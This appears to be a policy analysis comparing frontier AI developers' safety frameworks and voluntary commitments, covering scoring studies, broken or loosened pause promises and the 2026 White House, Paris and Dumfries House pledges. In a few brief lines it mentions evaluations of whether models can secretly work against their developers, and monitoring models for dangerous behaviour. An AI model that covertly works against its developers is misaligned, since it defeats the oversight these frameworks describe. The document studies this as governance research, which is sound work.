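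Outside bodies could help settle what a vague promise means. The Federal Trade Commission could decide that a company's reading of its own promise misled consumers, and the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could publish rulings on what "external" or "meaningful" means, but neither has yet done this for a safety threshold. Laws are also beginning to supply definitions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), asks companies for "clear and measurable thresholds". Courts can interpret terms too, but only after someone sues, which usually means after harm has occurred. Their decisions also bind people in only one country, so courts in California and France could each define a term precisely but differently.

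With no one to rule on disputed cases, companies are left to make their terms more precise by themselves, as they gain experience and read one another's frameworks. So far, the terms have become more precise at some companies and less precise at others. Meta has added numerical criteria but loosened its language. In the *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, Meta promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. In the new version, it promises to continue only if the risks are "within acceptable levels". Google DeepMind has added a lower tier and a glossary but left "severe" undefined. xAI has removed its number, and Anthropic has moved from lists of required safeguards for future models to a demand for strong arguments.

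An experiment could settle much of this argument. Researchers would take a model that anyone can download, run one trial of how much it helps novices, and give the results to several groups of experts. Each group would use a different company's framework to judge whether the model had crossed the threshold. If experts using the same framework disagreed, its wording would be too vague to apply consistently. If they agreed with one another but reached a different verdict from the other groups, the companies' thresholds would be clear but different, and better drafting alone wouldn't help. If nearly everyone reached the same verdict, the critics' worry about wording would look exaggerated, at least for biological weapons. The companies could then apply their own frameworks to the same results, and any gap between their verdicts and the experts' would show how much they rely on unwritten interpretations.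 Only this last step would need the companies' cooperation, since the frameworks are already public.

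## How far developers' safety frameworks agree

Developers' thresholds are probably most alike on biological weapons, but even these differ between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A whole framework covers much more, including which dangers a company tests for, how it protects its model weights, who can stop a release and who checks that the company does what it said it would. Researchers who have compared whole frameworks find that companies mostly write about the same subjects but promise quite different things.

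### What nearly every framework contains

In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR looked for nine elements in the twelve published frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of oversight | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
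| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements. Those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have all nine elements, while those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia account for 13 of the 19 missing elements. Only one company had such a framework in September 2023, so this is a lot of agreement to reach in a little over two years.

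The companies also worry about many of the same dangers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons, and eleven cover cyberattacks or malware. Only six list AI that automates AI research, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list large-scale manipulation. Cohere is the main exception, because its list includes malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, but no weapons of mass destruction.

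However, METR's method makes agreement easier to find. A list of common elements leaves out anything that only one company does, and it gives a framework the same credit for a vague sentence as for three pages of detail. METR warns that some of the policies differ substantially.

### Marking the frameworks against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) judged the same twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from an earlier proposal, partly by the same researchers, for adapting the practices of other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, to frontier AI. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

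The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (with safeguards, for example) and governing the whole process. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for partly addressing it, 50% for addressing it with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. There are also steps at 10%, 75% and 90%. A company that says it "may consider" an action scores lower than one that says it will take it.

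Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked it for consistency across companies. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can point to the exact judgement it disputes.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Best company | Best parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
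| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Low scores alone aren't evidence of fragmentation, since twelve identical frameworks could all score 18%. The last column is better evidence. It combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework. This combined framework would also score 18% if the twelve frameworks were identical, and 34% if Anthropic were the best on every criterion. It actually scores 54%, so many of the best provisions belong to companies with weaker frameworks overall. Amazon, for instance, describes its security for model weights in the most detail, and G42 is the only company with a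 proper management committee for AI risk.

The 54% is probably somewhat too high as a measure of what companies have written, because scoring involves judgement and taking the highest of twelve scores tends to favour generous ones. Stelling and colleagues also disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third overall and has some of the highest scores on individual criteria.

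### Different promises under the same heading

The six companies whose frameworks include all nine of METR's elements scored from 18% (Microsoft) to 34% (Anthropic) on SaferAI's criteria. The two comparisons are compatible because METR checked whether a framework covered a subject, while SaferAI assessed how much the company had promised about it.

METR credits eleven companies with security for model weights. One of them, xAI, said it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" without specifying them, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 0% for this. Amazon, which names its encryption standards, got 74%. METR credits nine companies with commitments on how often to test, but Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less on this, so at least four of METR's nine must have said very little. Among those that said more, Naver promised to test every three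 months or whenever performance rose sixfold, and Microsoft promised to test at least every six months.

All twelve frameworks include some form of oversight, but the forms vary widely. G42 promised an annual outside audit, and Anthropic promised an outside review of its procedures. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had no provision for internal audit of AI risk, and eight had no executive whose job was to manage that risk.

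The companies agree most closely on anything substantial in explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, for which ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. All twelve also omitted any promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none had more than a hint of a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had thought of.

### Discretion, and risk compared with competitors

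Outsiders may not be able to predict what a company will do, even from a detailed framework. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for dangerous models without promising to use any of them, and its leaders could make a decision without its safety advisers taking part. Two companies with identical lists of safeguards could therefore respond differently to the same test result.

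Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had released an equally dangerous model without similar safeguards, though it would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's biological threshold used a fixed baseline, but the company could still consider competitors' practices when deciding whether its safeguards were adequate.

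Suppose 10 in 100 novices can complete a harmless task that stands in for making a weapon when they use the best model on sale, and every company will release a new model if it helps at most 5 more of them succeed. If each release adds 5, the sixth raises the number to 40, four times the original. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that comparing new models with those already on sale can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. All the companies in this example follow the same rule, so uniform practice doesn't guarantee safety.

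Still, a company that holds back a model no more dangerous than models already on sale prevents little harm and loses customers. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly said that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. A fixed threshold would work better if all the companies adopted it together, but their separate frameworks don't provide for this.

### One term in two senses

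*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards such as ISO 31000. It found that the frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but often differ in terminology, use of particular processes and implementation.

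The term "risk criteria", for example, has two senses. In the standards, an organisation uses risk criteria to judge how much a risk matters, normally by considering how severe and how likely the harm is. In most of the frameworks, companies instead use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one lets fifty vetted laboratories use its model while the other publishes the weights for anyone to download. The models are on the same side of a capability threshold, but the second creates far more risk. If one company reports that its model is below a capability threshold and another reports that its remaining risk is acceptable, a reader can't tell which model is safer.

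*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* notes that when companies set capability thresholds, they often fail to specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model. This matters because a model that is no help to a beginner might let an experienced hacker automate an attack on a well-defended network.

The standards wouldn't solve every problem, because they predate general-purpose AI and their publishers revise them slowly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that some frameworks include measures that these general standards lack, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and stress tests by outsiders. But the standards require a company to give its risk managers enough money and staff, which most developers don't clearly promise in their frameworks.

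### Graders with related yardsticks

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies for the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu) got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

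These grades rank the five companies that both groups assessed in almost the same order as SaferAI's scores, with only Google DeepMind and Meta swapped. But the Future of Life Institute took its indicators and evidence for this part of the index from SaferAI, although its own reviewers chose the grades. SaferAI's staff also contributed to the Oxford comparison. METR is a separate organisation, but it introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, so it too is partly looking for what it recommended. The graders may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four unconnected studies would be.

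The ranking depends partly on which criteria are counted. If SaferAI had left out governance and averaged the other three groups, OpenAI would have scored higher than Anthropic, by about 33% to 29%, and Google DeepMind would have overtaken G42. The median would still have been about 16%, so the finding that most frameworks fall far short of other industries' practice doesn't depend on how much weight governance gets.

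The scores are also getting old. SaferAI and METR both assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, and METR's index now lists five later versions. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' promises had become weaker or less specific after revision, so a new comparison might show less agreement on halting development in particular.

Comparing only published frameworks makes developers look more alike than they are. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, but METR found only twelve frameworks to compare, nine of which set capability thresholds. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, had no published framework.

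### What companies write and what they do

A company may do more or less than its framework promises. SaferAI ignored research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models, because a test that a company ran once doesn't commit it to running the test again. This made the frameworks easier to compare, but a careful company that publishes little could score below a careless one with a well-written framework. SaferAI also checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could score well for a precise threshold that was much too high.

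The Future of Life Institute gave companies one grade for their safety frameworks and another for how they assess their models in practice. For assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, and the other four companies failed. Companies with the same grade can still run different tests. Reviewers praised OpenAI for covering the widest range of risks, and one reviewer praised Anthropic for testing whether models can do AI research on their own or secretly work against their developers.

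The reviewers also found that the leading companies share some omissions. None had run trials measuring how much its flagship model helps people do something dangerous, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a new model, and it said the testing finished after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

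Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume that their official reports are true, and only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. Bengio and colleagues found that standardised external audits are missing, and without them nobody can say with much confidence whether companies' practices are more or less alike than their documents.

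### When variety is useful

Differences between frameworks are most useful where nobody yet knows the right answer. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be true of risk analysis, where even a combination of the best parts of all twelve frameworks would score only 39%. Companies don't know how to turn a test result into a probability that people will die, so it makes sense for them to try different methods.

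Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had internal auditors and risk officers. Seven companies leave out internal audit, and nobody learns anything about AI from the omission. A company that combined the best governance provisions in the twelve frameworks would score 75% for governance. The median company scored 20% because it hadn't adopted what others already do.

Differences between frameworks are most harmful where one company's weak safeguards can undo the work of the others. If several developers have equally dangerous models, a thief will try to steal the least protected one, and Amazon's encryption does nothing to protect xAI's weights. Developers can differ much more in how they word the questions they use to test a model, as long as each of them finds out what its model can do.

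Some differences between the frameworks make sense because the companies differ. Ziosi and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI mainly make frontier AI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it alongside many other products. A single responsible officer might work well at Anthropic but badly at Google. But outsiders need to know who can stop a release, and the Future of Life Institute found this unclear at Google DeepMind.

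Naver and Microsoft test their models at different intervals, and comparing their results could show which interval is better. Both companies could record how much each model's measured abilities had grown since the previous test. If abilities often grew a lot in six months but little in three, Microsoft would have a good reason to adopt Naver's three-month interval. If neither company publishes these figures, both could keep their current intervals for years without finding out which is better.

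### What convergence would look like

SaferAI has kept its method fixed so that it can score later versions of the frameworks consistently. If frameworks were converging on better practice, the median score would rise towards the 54% that a framework combining the best existing parts would get. The gap between the median and that figure would be misleading on its own, because it would also shrink if the leading companies dropped their best provisions. Researchers should therefore also check whether the lowest scores on individual criteria are rising and the highest are not falling.

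Putting the companies' thresholds on a common scale would give better evidence of how far they agree. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a procedure for this, which would let outsiders compare and audit thresholds while leaving any company free to set a stricter one. It doesn't supply a final set of validated thresholds, and enforcement would need an oversight body that could audit companies and impose consequences. Even without enforcement, outsiders could see whether two companies' thresholds were close or only had similar names.

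The most direct evidence of a common practice would come from what companies do. Auditors could compare ten releases of models with similar abilities, recording how long each company tested, what access outsiders had, which safeguards the company added and whether it delayed the release. If the records were similar for most of the companies, that would show a common practice even if their frameworks used different words. Auditors would need to look most closely at releases where a test went badly and a competitor was about to launch, because companies can easily agree on a procedure that never delays a release.

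## Whether companies keep commitments that become costly

AI companies made their first joint promises in July 2023, so outsiders can now compare what they promised with what they did. Several companies have loosened or dropped promises since then, and people disagree about why. Critics think companies keep promises only while doing so demands little of them, as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But a company may also change a promise because it has learned from experience that the promise was a bad one.

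### What sixteen companies could show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check so far of whether companies keep their commitments. It scores all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

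For each company and indicator, two researchers independently searched material the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They gave a 1 if they found enough evidence and a 0 if they didn't. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average was probably 53.3%, the figure in the published paper's results, because it fits the separate averages for companies that signed in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024. The paper's abstract gives 54%, the conference's website gives 52% and a preprint gives 53%.

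The companies scored lowest on security for model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none met all three indicators. The table shows how much the results varied between promises.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report what the model shouldn't be used for | 15 |
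| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks named in the pledge | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The promises at the top of the table cost almost nothing. Companies that want customers would tell them what their models can do anyway, and all sixteen earned the point for a forum by belonging to the same US government consortium. Sharing secrets with officials or monitoring their own staff for spies takes more money and goodwill. The last row is an exception, because companies of this size could easily pay for some public education.

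The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They are also among the largest developers and have the most to report, so this doesn't show that membership made them keep their promises.

### Silence and inaction

A score of 0 may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, since a detailed description could help a thief. Still, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so others could probably disclose more. Some of the companies with zeros develop few models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights barely applies to them.

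Some scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks on the four indicators for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated media, in many cases because they made no audio or image models. Those indicators are worth 13 percentage points of the total. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

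Assessors have reached different conclusions about the same promises. In July 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that OpenAI had broken its promise to reward people for reporting flaws, because its programme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to December, gave OpenAI both points for this commitment. Either OpenAI had changed its programme by then or the assessors applied different standards. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, but often weakly.

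The scores also don't measure how much the pledges changed what companies did. Companies were already red-teaming their models before July 2023, and one that carried on would get the same points as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that, within six months of making a commitment, companies report what they have done to meet it, which would help separate new work from old.

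### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. METR's index from about that time lists frameworks from ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. Of the four companies that signed later, Magic and Nvidia had frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not.

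The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors technology companies, also judged the frameworks' contents. In a press release nine days after the deadline, it reported that ten of the sixteen companies had failed to fulfil some part of the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks (The Midas Project, 2025). Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), The Midas Project's tracker listed six companies as having complied fully, four partly and six as having fallen short.

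The deadline clearly had some effect. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. But most of the new frameworks appeared around the deadline, and companies that missed it seem to have felt little pressure afterwards. In December 2025, METR listed the same twelve companies as in its earlier index, out of twenty signatories. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) still had no framework in June 2026, two years after signing.

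These two failures are hard to blame on cost, because writing a framework takes a few people a few months at most. Mistral objected to the institute's index more generally, telling Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that it penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. That may be a fair complaint about the grades, but Meta was also publishing its weights when it released its first framework.

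A company can also publish a framework without fully carrying it out. According to the institute's June 2026 entries, Anthropic and Meta were carrying out most of what their frameworks describe, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it.

### When a launch is close

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google published a short one about three weeks later and subsequently added more on dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

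Google had said in the spring that the release was experimental and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. After the letter, it told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for reporting on a new model, so Google could argue that it had complied. But the public was already using the model and had no way to read about its risks.

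Writing a model card takes little effort, but a company that commits to having one ready on launch day must finish its tests before launching, and a competitor may launch in the meantime.

OpenAI faced the same pressure with GPT-4o in 2024. It rushed internal testing in one week, according to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer, and a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI had promised to test its models and did test this one, which shows that a company under pressure can shorten a test without breaking a promise to carry it out.

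OpenAI made another promise that was expensive from the start. In July 2023 it said it would give a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The following May, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. Unusually, the promise included a number, which made the shortfall easier to see, but outsiders learned of it only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

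### Safeguards that depend on a rival

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that the company could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

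OpenAI's reasoning makes sense in some cases, because refusing a request protects few people if a competitor's model will answer it. But the last condition only requires OpenAI's safeguards to stay stricter than the competitor's, which could allow a large cut. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stopped 20%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stopped only 30% and still meet the condition. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent such a cut, and OpenAI would decide whether the cut exceeded that limit.

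OpenAI published this clause in advance, so using it wouldn't break a promise. But anyone who relied on the earlier framework now has a promise whose strength depends partly on how the least careful company in the market behaves.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known costly promise. Its 2023 policy divided models into safety levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, was slightly less direct: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures.

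Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. First, it had found the thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended.

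The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. Finally, it said it might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels alone, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strictest security standard for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible".

In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on competition, writing that a "collective action problem" drove the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also told Business Insider, as quoted by Firstpost, that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

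Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, whatever its competitors do. For more dangerous models, it now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but won't commit to adopting all of them on its own. It promises to follow them in some cases if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It now also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, whose contents it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

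By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, said companies were now planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, but leaves that judgement to Anthropic. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several members of its panel share its concerns.

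The Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". David Krueger, an AI researcher on the panel, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", but welcomed chief executives' recent gestures towards a coordinated pause. Anthropic had already argued in February that stopping alone could make the world less safe.

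The institute still ranked Anthropic first among the nine developers, though with only a C+ overall. Publicly criticising a company for dropping a promise gives other companies a reason not to make one.

### Whether only cheap promises survive

Most of this evidence supports the critics. Companies joined forums and described their products, but few disclosed how they guarded against insiders. Google reported on its model after the launch, when delaying the report would no longer delay the model. Four leading companies weakened their promises to pause, which could have been the most expensive promises to keep.

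Some companies have nevertheless kept expensive promises. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute includes this case in its 2026 index, even though it criticises the company's other military work. The same index describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually gave up earlier bans on military uses, so the restriction Anthropic kept was narrower than its original one.

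Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are a less clear example, since the promise to introduce them was never very expensive to keep. The company introduced them in May 2025 because its policy required them, and developed new filters to detect dangerous questions and answers. In its February announcement, Anthropic said it had done this "at reasonable costs".

Companies have also failed to keep commitments that would have cost them little. Mistral and Z.ai could have published a framework for far less than the cost of training a model. Eight of the sixteen White House signatories scored zero on rewards for people who report flaws, although such rewards are inexpensive and companies have good reason to advertise them. Neglect, vague wording and lack of interest can also lead companies to break their commitments.

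It is also hard to tell how much a promise to pause has burdened any company so far, because it requires nothing until a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic says in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". On that account, Anthropic kept its promise for more than two years and then dropped it without ever having had to pause, so those years provide very little evidence of whether it would have.

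### Learning from experience and giving way to rivals

Companies should sometimes change their promises when they learn something new. If Anthropic discovers that a test can't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one, it would be foolish to keep using the test just because its policy requires it. The Seoul commitments also allow companies to change their approach as the science develops.

Anthropic's reasons support different changes to its policy. Ambiguous tests are a reason to write better thresholds, but not to stop promising to pause. If anything, a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful, and Anthropic says it added safeguards in such cases. RAND's finding is a better reason to revise the policy, because a company can't keep a promise to provide security that nobody knows how to achieve, but a promise to pause was meant for this situation.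 Only the argument about competitors explains why Anthropic would carry on without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic could still be right about that. Suppose it paused development for a year and a less careful company took the lead. Its customers and researchers might leave for that company, and governments might listen to it less. The pause would have delayed one developer's models without making anyone else's safer. But a pause by a leading developer could also alarm governments into acting, and might give other developers the confidence to slow down. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because no leading company has tried a pause.

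Even if Anthropic made the right decision, its reasoning supports the critics' main claim. Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote these promises, yet it concluded that it couldn't keep the most important one on its own. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute points out that all of them want companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None has promised to pause first, or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide. If the companies mean what they say, they are in a stag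 hunt, where each will be strict once it trusts the others to be. But a company that never intended to pause could safely endorse one on these conditions.

The direction in which a company revises its promises can help show whether it is learning about risk or retreating. A company that is learning should find some of its promises too weak and others too strong. Some revisions have made promises stricter. Anthropic has added risk reports and outside reviews, and Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company. But these stricter parts mainly require more testing and writing, while the parts that have been loosened concern stopping development or deployment. A company that was learning about risk might make this pattern of revisions by chance, but one would expect it from a company that was short of time.

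Frequent revisions make it harder to track whether companies keep their commitments. METR lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026 alone, so anyone checking what Anthropic had promised when it released a particular model has to find the version that applied that day.

### A record that could settle the question

To properly test the critics' claim that companies break expensive promises, someone outside the companies would need to maintain a register of promises. Each entry would contain the promise's exact wording and an estimate of what keeping it would cost. The estimate has to be made before the company keeps or breaks the promise. Otherwise people will tend to call a promise expensive because a company broke it, which would make the claim true by definition.

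The register would then record when each promise began to bind. For a safety framework, that is the day a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, or that the company can no longer rule this out. Promises that never reached this point would not be counted as kept or broken. This would remove most of the easy successes and probably leave only a few dozen cases, but those would be informative. If companies kept the burdensome promises in this group about as often as the easy ones, the critics would be wrong about incentives.

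Companies already publish some of the information needed to check whether they keep their commitments. Wang and colleagues praise a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Anthropic has also promised to keep old versions of its safety roadmap online, and to try not to lower goals simply because it missed them. In a year or two, a reader could check whether it kept the second promise by comparing the goals it missed with the goals it changed.

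There is no dated account of what companies knew when they changed their commitments. Anthropic says it rewrote its policy before reaching the levels at which the old promises would have become very hard to keep. An auditor with access to its internal test results from the winter of 2025–26 and the drafts of the new policy could determine whether its models were still well short of those levels or whether the company dropped its promise just as a model was about to cross one.

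## Whether voluntary pledges reach across borders

Even a pledge that is fully kept covers only the models of the company that made it, so a safety practice can become global only if developers in other countries follow it too. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies backed three new sets of pledges, released in Washington, Paris and London. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all three. No Chinese developer appears on any of the published lists.

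### Three pledges in ten weeks

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September. One of the six, xAI, is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and report the results to a committee of independent directors. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign. Londoño thinks the accord could lead to a standard for self-regulation. Wheeler objects that the companies still define their own oversight.

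The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, share information about serious incidents and publish test results in a standard format. There are at least two official lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI only on the Canadian one. The wording also differs slightly. Both copies call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Dutch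 copy also includes verification.

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December, are much more general. King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks on international affairs, worked out the ten principles with them over the autumn. The most specific ones concern how people use AI, and say that decisions to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or freedom, must stay with a human (Faisal, 2026, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*).

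| | White House Joint Commitment | Paris Declaration | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on Canada's list only | No list of signatories; participants from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others |
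| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | None, though officials took part |
| Main promises | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit, board oversight | Common evaluation framework, disclosure of risks, means of shutting models down, incident reporting | Ten values, including human accountability and safety by design |
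| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator, chosen by the company, assesses its controls | Independent evaluation of models where "appropriate"; oversight by national authorities | None |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None | None |
| Consequences of breach | None announced | None stated | None |

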